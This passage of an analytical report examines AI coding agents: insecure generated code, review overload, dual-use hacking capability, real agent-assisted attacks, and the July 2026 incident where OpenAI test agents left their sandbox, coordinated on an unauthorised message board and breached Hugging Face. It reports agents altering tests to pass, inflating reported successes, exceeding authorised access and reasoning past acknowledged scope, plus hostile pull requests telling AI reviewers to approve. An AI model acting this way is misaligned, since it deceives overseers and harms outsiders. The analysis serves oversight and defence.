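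Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families on 119 short tasks, generating 100 programs for each task. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did. But no family closed the gap between working code and secure code, and the newest models from Google and OpenAI reintroduced some kinds of flaw that their predecessors had avoided. A team should therefore repeat its security checks when it changes models, even if the new model is better overall.

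Reviewers may also be too confident. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, which *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reviews, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing an agent's, so the study is only indirect evidence about the employee at the shop.

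### Tests that an agent can change

The passing tests also reassured the employee. But METR reported in June 2025, in a finding cited by Cheong and colleagues, that leading models had changed tests or scoring code to raise their scores. In the gift card example, the agent could make the failing test pass by correcting the code that calculates tax, or by changing the test so that it passed when customers were taxed twice. Either way, the summary would show that all tests passed.

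Developers expect that agents may weaken tests. One of the configuration files that Gao and colleagues read includes an instruction not to "delete or weaken tests just to make them pass". A safer method is to keep the tests used to judge the code where the agent can't change them. Wu and colleagues hid their tests and ran them in a fresh environment, to which they copied only the code that the agent was allowed to edit. A company can do much the same by running the previous version of its tests on the new code before anyone reviews it. When a feature requires different tests, a person should approve the changes to them separately.

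Protected tests can still be bad. Wu and colleagues took many of their cases from an existing collection and found that some of its security tests inspected the text of the code instead of running it, so a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comments. Their experts rewrote all the tests for the selected cases so that each security test attacked the running program.

### Twice as many changes to review

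An attentive reviewer with enough time could catch many of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens to review time. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged.

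Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early-2025 level. AI may not have caused the whole increase. The main estimate from He and colleagues, which compares each developer's output with their own earlier output and with their coworkers' output in the same month, is 1.46 times. But reviewers have to deal with all the additional pull requests, whatever caused them.

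Suppose a reviewer at the shop spends 10 hours a week on 20 pull requests, or 30 minutes on each. At 2.09 times the volume, she would get about 42 and have about 14 minutes for each in the same 10 hours. Keeping to 30 minutes each would take almost 21 hours. The median pull request at He and colleagues' company also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If hers grew as much and she still had only 10 hours, her time per changed line would fall from about 51 seconds to 14.

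The company had more people reviewing by the end, but total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and human review became both rarer and thinner:

| What He and colleagues measured | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
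| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, both before and after. The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. This is what one would expect from people running out of time, though an approval without a comment may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

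Reviewers do not seem to check AI-written code less carefully than other code. After the target, AI-written pull requests at the company drew about 9% more comments from people than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents also drew more comments on average than those written by people, although they merged faster.

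Other studies suggest that volume is the problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations, where human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code. AI-written changes received human review less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for who contributed them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source pull requests made by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Some of these pull requests may come from projects with only one active member, where nobody else could review them.

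### Whether flat revert rates answer the worry

Despite this, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, and across the company that share fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

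This is good evidence against the simplest worry, that hurried approvals let through a lot of code that crashed or charged customers the wrong amount. If they had, engineers would have had to reverse more code.

But engineers reverse a change only if they notice a fault, connect it to that change, and decide that undoing it is the best remedy. If the order page keeps addresses forever, nothing stops working, so nobody will reverse it for that reason. A blind customer who can't reorder may shop elsewhere without reporting the problem. The flaw that exposes strangers' orders could go unnoticed for years, until a researcher or a thief finds it. Revert rates are therefore least informative about the faults that a quick look at a working page also misses.

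The number of faults can also grow while the rate stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts fell as a share of pull requests. The company made 3.1 times as many changes, so it would have about 3.1 times as many hidden faults even if each change were as safe as before.

The merge rate is even less reassuring, because lenient reviewing also raises it. He et al. call the rate essentially flat, but the share of changes that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. This could mean that reviewers were still rejecting bad work, or that developers were abandoning more of their agents' attempts.

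The lost reviews may also have been catching few faults, or the AI tools may have caught the same ones. The company's records can't distinguish these explanations, because automated review spread as human review declined. A better test would take a random sample of merged changes from before and after the decline, hide the dates, and pay experts to search them for security and privacy faults. Even if the two periods did equally well, the decline would still be a loss, because engineers also use review to learn each other's code and maintain their skill at checking it.

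### Letting software do the reviewing

AI tools can review the agent-written code that people would never have read in full. They can examine every line of every change within minutes, at any hour, and they have already found dozens of real flaws in cURL. A model may still be useful as a reviewer when the same kind of model wrote the code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) argues that models' growing skill at finding and exploiting flaws is separate from how securely they write code, so a model that writes a vulnerable web page might spot the flaw when asked to attack it.

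An automated reviewer adds most to human review when it catches the flaws that people miss. Suppose, hypothetically, that a human reviewer and an AI tool each miss 30% of serious flaws. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of flaws get past both, but if they miss the same flaws, 30% do. If the tool replaces the person, as it partly did at the company He and colleagues studied, 30% get through whether or not their misses overlap. He and colleagues did not measure how many faults the tools caught, and they note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools.

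The tool can't find some faults unless somebody gives it more information. It can't detect that ten years is too long to keep an address if the shop has never set a limit. Once the shop sets a limit of 90 days, the tool can look for code that breaks it, and so can an ordinary program. The tool is also an agent that reads text from strangers. A hostile pull request could contain instructions to approve it, so the tool should not be able to merge code from outsiders by itself.

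Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows automated review without a person approving each action, but it requires somebody who understands what the tool misses and accepts responsibility for relying on it. The shop could find out what the tool misses by adding known faults to copies of old pull requests and counting how many the tool catches. Until then, the shop has little basis for letting the tool's approval replace a person's.

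He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. If 27 of the reviewer's 42 weekly requests only correct spelling or adjust colours, and automated checks handle those, she can spend 40 minutes of her 10 hours on each of the other 15. Those 15 should include every change that touches payments, logins, customer data, logs or tests. The shop should sort requests by fixed rules about which files a change touches, because an agent that can label its own work as minor can avoid her review.

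## Judging whether an agent can be turned to attack

An agent that can find security flaws in the shop's code has most of the skills it would need to break into the shop's systems. Anyone who connects or releases such an agent has to judge how much damage an attacker could do with it and how many flaws it could help people repair.

### A definition that leaves out kitchen knives

Export laws use "dual use" for goods with both civilian and military purposes. In its widest sense, the term covers anything that people could use for good or ill. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, object that this sense would include kitchen knives, which are used in at least half of knife crimes, although it would be strange to blame the manufacturers. A definition this broad doesn't help anyone decide which tools need special care.

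Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest requiring "a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm" through malicious or negligent use. They draw on a debate in biology over work published in 2012 on altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The researchers said the work would help protect public health, while critics said it created a serious new risk. The requirement would cover an altered virus that could start a pandemic, but not a knife, which can't do harm on anything like that scale.

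This is a much better test, though Grinbaum and Adomaitis don't apply it strictly. They want to treat all research on powerful generative AI as dual use, partly because of unforeseen misuses, which nobody can demonstrate.

The useful evidence about a particular agent is what it has done in tests or real attacks, and how many victims one person could reach with it. How much the agent adds to the tools attackers already have also matters, though the criterion leaves it out. Criminals write malicious programs in text editors, but any one editor adds almost nothing, because another would do just as well. An agent that meets the criterion deserves scrutiny before release, but it may still be worth releasing, since the criterion doesn't count benefits.

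### The work that repair and attack share

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks its agent whether the new order page could show one customer's orders to another. The agent reads the code and suspects that the page doesn't check whether an order belongs to the customer who is logged in. It creates two invented customers on a test copy and tries to open one customer's order while logged in as the other. If the order opens, the flaw is real, and the agent adds the check and repeats the attempt to confirm that it now fails.

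A thief's agent would take much the same steps, except that it would probably have to work without the source code and would open a real customer's order. The two agents' tasks diverge only after the attempt succeeds, when one writes a fix and the thief's copies everyone's orders.

Trying out a suspected flaw is the dangerous step, but a developer can't easily remove it, because an agent that skips it will often report imaginary flaws, like those that overwhelmed cURL's maintainers. Leaving hacking out of a model's training wouldn't solve the problem either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, regards attack skills as a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

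Some skills, such as avoiding detection, matter mainly to attackers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, but success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. One comparison of two models can't establish a pattern, but it suggests that skills useful to both attackers and defenders can improve without a similar gain in the skills that mainly help attackers.

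### Uncertain behaviour, impact and users

Happe and colleagues argue that hacking agents differ from older security tools because nobody can fully predict what such an agent will do, how far its effects will reach, or who will be able to use it. The older tools include Nessus, which scans systems for known flaws, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks. They are used by penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

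| | Nessus | Metasploit | Coding agent with a command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Follows fixed rules; repeat scans give almost the same results | Runs the attack its user selects | Writes its own commands, which can differ each time |
| Impact | Usually just a report, though a scan can upset delicate industrial equipment | Depends on the target its user selects | Anything its network connection and credentials can reach |
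| Users | People who can interpret the results | Many more people than could write such attacks themselves | Anyone who can describe a goal |

Each kind of uncertainty has a precedent, and when a tool has only one, limits on the other two can compensate. A scan could do serious damage in a power plant, but few people can get onto the plant's network. Metasploit gave many more people working attacks, but it has a fixed set of modules and the user still chooses their targets. Happe and colleagues know of no earlier kind of hacking tool that was uncertain in all three ways.

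Somebody who writes an attack on a specific flaw can warn the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing, but somebody who writes a general hacking agent has no particular maker to warn. They also can't know how capable the agent will become, because users can later connect it to a better model. One such agent, Cochise, became 16 to 25 times as successful with the models released around the end of 2025.

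The claim that the combination is new is true only of tools, because anyone with enough money could already hire a criminal hacker, whose methods and damage were just as hard to predict. Happe and colleagues themselves compare building an agent to teaching students how to hack. But a hacker is expensive, may refuse the job and can go to prison, and nobody can start a thousand copies of one. Agents are new in offering much of a hired hacker's flexibility at the price of software.

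The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave a similar assessment in November 2026, after responding to numerous attacks that used agents. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA said these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change attackers' methods or the flaws they target. This supports Happe and colleagues' claims about users and impact more than their claims about behaviour.

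The argument is weaker when the owner controls the agent's surroundings. If the shop runs its coding agent in a closed container that can reach only a test copy, the agent is still unpredictable, but it can't attack another company. The shop can judge its own agent largely by what the agent can reach. But somebody who downloads the same agent to commit crimes won't use the container, so a developer who publishes an agent should assume that some users will remove every limit.

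### How ordinary coding agents perform as hackers

An agent doesn't need special hacking features to be good at breaking into websites. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tested general coding agents on 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each containing a hidden code that the agent could get only by breaking in. OpenAI's Codex CLI did best of the three agents they compared, so they also ran it with two newer models. They used its ordinary settings and ran each model through the applications twice.

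Codex broke into an average of 67.3% of the 104 applications with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The newer models also had larger budgets, but this doesn't explain most of the gain, because GPT-5.5 broke into 89 applications (85.6%) within GPT-5's limit of 75 cents per application.

Adding instructions about security testing made the GPT-5 agent slightly worse. Two published systems designed for penetration testing outscored plain Codex by 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points with the same or nearly the same model, but switching Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 raised its score by 25 points. A company can't assume that its agent is harmless just because the vendor sells it as a programming assistant. It should also assume that changing the model changes what the agent could do to an outsider.

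The results also show how unpredictable agents are. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 applications on each pass, but 22 applications had a different outcome the second time.

These scores don't show that an agent could break into 92% of real websites. Every application in the test had a known flaw and no defenders, and each was a single target rather than a whole network. The benchmark is also public, so the models may have learned about its tasks in training.

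### From one website to a whole network

AISI's simulated company networks come closer to a real attack, because an agent has to chain many steps across several machines. In the first network, The Last Ones, an attacker needs 32 steps to get from an initial foothold to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete this network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version was better on this network, but it also completed a second network that the first version had not.

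Even a success rate of 3 in 10 is worrying, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent and nobody noticed them, an attacker who tried ten times at that rate would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. But the network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

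AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). AISI announced on 1 December that two had:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
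| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several limits of the tests. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A router error also let the models reach internal systems directly, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside.

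Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict AISI's result. The most likely explanation is that the two evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A buyer who reads that a model can or can't defeat hardened systems should ask which defences were running and where the model started.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

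The pace of improvement supports that advice. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The estimate is rough because it relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

### Attacks on real organisations

Criminals were using coding agents well before these test results. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes a case, disclosed by Anthropic in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort the victims. The agent helped choose what to steal and how much ransom to demand.

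In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the group is sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The operators had told the agent that they were doing legitimate security testing. The agent also reported successes it had not achieved, so the operators still had to check its results. The estimate comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own product, so it is less certain than the fact that the campaign took place.

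A year later, the Singapore security company CloudSek described an agent stealing more than 2,000 national security documents from the government of Tajikistan. Satter reports in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say* that the hackers used Hermes, an open-source framework for running agents. They gave the agent instructions, and it planned and carried out the attacks, kept notes and wrote reports. After breaking into the government's document system, the agent wrote a program to download and sort the files.

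CloudSek learned this because the hackers accidentally left a server open to the internet. The recovered instructions are good evidence that an agent did much of the work, but the evidence about who gave them is weaker. CloudSek blames a group that other researchers have linked to Kazakhstan, and says the hackers spoke Russian, worked Kazakh office hours and often used a home internet connection in the country. These clues point to Kazakhstan, but a careful group could fake most of them, and they don't show that the government ordered the theft.

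Public cases show that agents have helped attackers steal from real organisations, which meets the "demonstrable" part of the test for dual use. We can't tell from these cases how common such attacks are, because both campaigns were discovered through a company's monitoring or the attackers' carelessness.

ARTEX provides better evidence of scale. A developer published this open-source hacking agent in July 2026, saying it was for authorised testing, and attackers were using it by August. The FBI warned in November that it let people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, and that some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a system. The developer had withdrawn ARTEX in October, but copies continued to spread, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026). Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages open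 to the internet in early November.

Some reports exaggerate ARTEX's success. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) says an attack on customers of a backup service gave the hackers access to more than 2,250 organisations' systems, but NDTV Profit describes these as attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that a security company confirmed at least 162 compromises, or about 7% of the attempts. That is still a lot of victims for one campaign, because a tool that usually fails can do serious harm when trying another target takes little effort.

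### 423 Firefox fixes in a month

The best evidence for the defensive side comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and used Mythos Preview to look for flaws. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla figures showing that it made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with about 258 in all of 2025, an average of 21.5 a month. Firefox 150 included 271 fixes for flaws found with Mythos Preview.

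These figures don't show how many attacks Mozilla prevented. Some of the flaws may have been minor or hard to exploit, and criminals might never have found others. April's total probably also included a backlog from earlier years. If so, the monthly total should fall once Mozilla clears it, and a lower number next year could be a good sign.

Even so, each fix protects everyone who installs the update, and Firefox normally updates itself. Other software is improving too. Happe and colleagues report that the number of publicly catalogued flaws reached record levels in March and April 2026. They also report that maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, attribute the rise in their share to better bug reports, including those produced with AI. A record number of known flaws can mean that people are finding old mistakes faster rather than that software is getting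 worse.

Agents can also help with the repairs. In December 2025, OpenAI was testing one that searches code for flaws and suggests fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. But somebody still has to check each fix, which is easier for Mozilla, with its paid engineers, than for a volunteer project.

A single search can miss flaws that a second would find. On the second pass with GPT-5, Codex broke into 11 of the 34 applications it had failed to break into the first time. An attacker could by chance find a flaw that a defender using the same model missed. A team that can afford it should run its search several times before releasing software, and again when a better model comes out.

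### Who gains, now and later

In June 2024, US officials thought AI gave defenders a clear advantage, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from 'unsophisticated threat actors'* (2024). At the time, hackers mostly used it to write simple scripts, correct errors and improve deceptive emails. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes another argument for optimism, that criminals lacked the money and computing power to build their own AI tools. ARTEX has badly weakened that argument because it is free and works with cheap models that other companies run.

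Happe and colleagues now expect attackers to gain in the short run. An attacker needs only one way in and can fail many times. Suppose an attempt costs $170, roughly the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and succeeds against one company in twenty. Each break-in would then cost $3,400 on average, which a single ransom could easily cover.

Attackers can also act as soon as they find a flaw, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. If the shop installs updates once a month, it waits about 15 days on average after a fix comes out. Daily updates would cut that to half a day. Publishing a fix can help attackers in the meantime, because they can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong.

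In the long run, defenders have some advantages that attackers can't easily match. They can search the source code before anyone else sees the product, and a fix lasts unless somebody reintroduces the mistake. They can also delete unneeded code, as the Linux maintainers did in April 2026 when they removed about 138,000 lines, including old network drivers. If each new version contains fewer flaws than the last, attackers should gradually run out of easy targets.

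But agents are also writing new code very quickly, and Wu and colleagues' benchmark showed that code that works can still be insecure. If companies release new code faster than they check it, the number of flaws will grow. Defensive agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how well the software is maintained. Firefox has engineers, frequent updates and early access to strong models, so it could become much safer. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old internal services. The owners often don't know these systems are exposed. Until they repair them or take them offline, attackers are likely to gain more there than defenders.

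### Restricting the strongest models

Developers can influence who benefits first by choosing how to release a model. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Its partners in Project Glasswing, an alliance for testing software security, included rival AI companies. OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra widely available but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

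OpenAI had classified Astra's cyber abilities as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems on its own. This criterion is close to a strict version of the dual-use test because it depends on what the model can do, not on whether someone can imagine a misuse.

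Restricted access gives defenders a head start, which Mozilla evidently used well, but it won't keep the ability from attackers for long. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's estimate, based on AISI's reporting, that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and that models comparable to Astra will probably be openly available during 2027. Vetted organisations should therefore use the delay to fix both their own software and software that many others depend on.

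### The case for open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Withdrawing ARTEX failed to stop it, which shows how little a developer can do after copies have spread. But open weights let defenders work without a company's permission, keep sensitive data on their own machines and study how the model behaves.

Happe and colleagues favour open weights for these reasons, but they recommend keeping models with offensive hacking abilities closed and checking the identity of anyone who uses them. If attack skills are a by-product of general progress, that exception may cover most strong coding models. A developer could test each model before release, keep it closed while it offers attackers much more than existing open models do, and review the decision as others catch up. Some attackers would eventually gain access, but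 defenders would have had time to prepare.

### When safeguards block the defenders

Refusing risky requests lets a developer serve the general public without vetting everyone, but it often depends on guessing a person's purpose from the text of a request. Investigating an attack involves examining malicious programs, stolen passwords and the attacker's commands, so an investigator's request can look very much like a criminal's.

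In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use Anthropic's Opus, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so they switched to an open-weight model. The safeguards delayed people responding to a real attack, who could continue only because another developer had published a capable model.

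Even a fairly accurate filter will often block defenders, because most people who ask for help with security are probably not criminals. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 requests to examine malicious code come from defenders and 10 from attackers. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers and only 10% of the defenders would block 9 attackers and 99 defenders. Making it stricter would stop at most one more attacker.

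Vetting helps because it gives the developer information that isn't in the request. A developer that already knows who works on Hugging Face's security team can let them do things it would refuse a stranger. Hugging Face has to arrange this before an attack, because there may be little time to apply during one. It should also check in advance that its chosen model will carry out a realistic investigation, and keep an open-weight model ready in case the chosen one refuses.

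An approved user may still have bad intentions, and criminals could steal an approved account, so the developer still needs to monitor how people use the model. It can also limit an approved account to the customer's own systems, which would let the shop test its order page without letting anyone test a competitor's.

### Who chooses the defenders

Restricted access gives a few companies great power over who can protect themselves. Most of the strongest models come from the United States and China, and governments can influence who gets them. Happe and colleagues note that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. A hospital in Kenya may run the same vulnerable software as one in California but be much less likely to join an American company's programme.

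Developers can fairly reply that every additional user makes a leak or misuse more likely, and that the hospital in Kenya benefits when Mozilla repairs a browser that both hospitals use. The hospital would gain nothing from equal access if it also armed the people attacking it. This is a good reason to start with the makers of widely used software, but it doesn't justify choosing mainly customers, business partners or organisations from one country.

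The hospital also has software that no American company will check for it, such as a local billing system. A developer could let trusted security teams in more countries examine such systems for their owners, without having to give every hospital access. Happe and colleagues suggest international oversight, possibly modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, but admit that relations between governments currently favour an arms race.

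New rules for AI models should explicitly exempt ordinary security work from the start, to avoid the problems of an earlier attempt at international control. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added software for breaking into computers to their control list. Security researchers objected that the rules would hinder work such as reporting a flaw to a company abroad. The United States declined to implement the original wording, and the members later narrowed it.

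Identity checks can also exclude people who work alone. A volunteer who maintains a library used in thousands of products may have no employer to vouch for them and no money for a subscription. Developers should judge such applicants by the software they maintain, publish the criteria, and give anyone they refuse a reason and a chance to appeal.

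## Testing autonomous agents without harming outsiders

Evaluators need to test an agent to judge what it might do to outsiders, but the tests can themselves harm outsiders. An evaluator can run the agent on a copy of the live systems, with invented companies and no outside connection. This avoids harming anyone, but the copy contains only what its builders thought to include, and the agent may act differently if it detects that it is in a copy. Connecting the agent to the real internet gives more realistic evidence, but anyone the agent reaches becomes part of an experiment without having agreed to it.

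In July 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each discovered that their tests had reached outsiders. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, agents that AISI was testing had tried to trick an open-source maintainer, and Anthropic's agents had broken into three organisations. Penetration testing and research on human subjects have long-standing rules for preventing this kind of harm.

### Permission from the right people

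Before a penetration test, the tester and the client normally agree in writing which systems the tester may attack, which methods are off limits, when the work will happen and whom to call if something breaks. A tester who finds a way from the client's network into a supplier's has to stop there, because the client can't consent for the supplier.

Permission gives testers little protection if it comes from the wrong party. In 2019, Iowa's court administration hired two testers to break into courthouses and gave them a signed authorisation. Police still arrested them at a county-owned courthouse, and they went to jail. County officials said the state had no right to authorise the break-in. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

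Under US rules, researchers studying people normally explain the study's purpose and risks, get each participant's consent and let anyone leave. A review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must then explain the study to participants afterwards, where appropriate.

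Security testing and human-subjects research have different rules about who has to agree. A company can hire a tester to send trick emails to its staff without asking each of them, but a researcher who wanted to do the same would need their consent or a waiver. An agent on the open internet can break into a system and deceive a person in the same run, so its evaluator has to consider both sets of rules.

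Research ethics rules can fail to cover people affected by an experiment, as a case from 2020 shows. Researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, to see whether reviewers would notice the flaws. The researchers said they made sure that nobody merged the flawed code. The university's review board had decided that this was not research on human subjects. The maintainers objected to being experimented on, and one of them barred the university from contributing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

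The maintainers were right, because the study worked by deceiving particular people and using up their time, even if its subject was a review process. An evaluator can't ask everyone on the internet for consent, so the only way to respect these rules is to limit whom the agent can reach.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, to decide what safeguards they would need before release. In its benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent receives vulnerable software and must retrieve a hidden text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

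To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that its products use to block dangerous requests. During these tests, it also wasn't using its software for monitoring the models' written reasoning. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they left their test environment and, on 11 July, started running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine its records, and they produced the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

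According to OpenAI's technical report, over three days the agents copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and messaging platform. They also posted some private data in public datasets and used accounts or computing space belonging to customers of two other companies.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. But the company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, not knowing that it came from a safety test.

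Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems led to an investigation that found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and the public on 21 July.

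OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating the same way. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

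### What the agents were after

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. In August, OpenAI also said that looking up solutions was a main reason for the attack. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer, the software that graded them, rather than to steal answers.

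Many agents had already worked out the flags by an unintended route. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would reject any flag not obtained by exploiting the right flaw. So they looked for records of other runs that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent got the flag, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score.

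OpenAI's report also describes this, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact. Some agents searched for solutions early on. But the difference in emphasis matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described the attack as out of scope in their written reasoning and joined anyway, which weakens Fortune's suggestion that the agents didn't see this as cheating. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

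The tasks themselves probably made things worse, because an agent with an impossible task and no approved way to give up can only fail or cheat. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were accidentally impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. The company set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. Their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should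 cover both and admits that this could take weeks or months.

### A real maintainer in a government test

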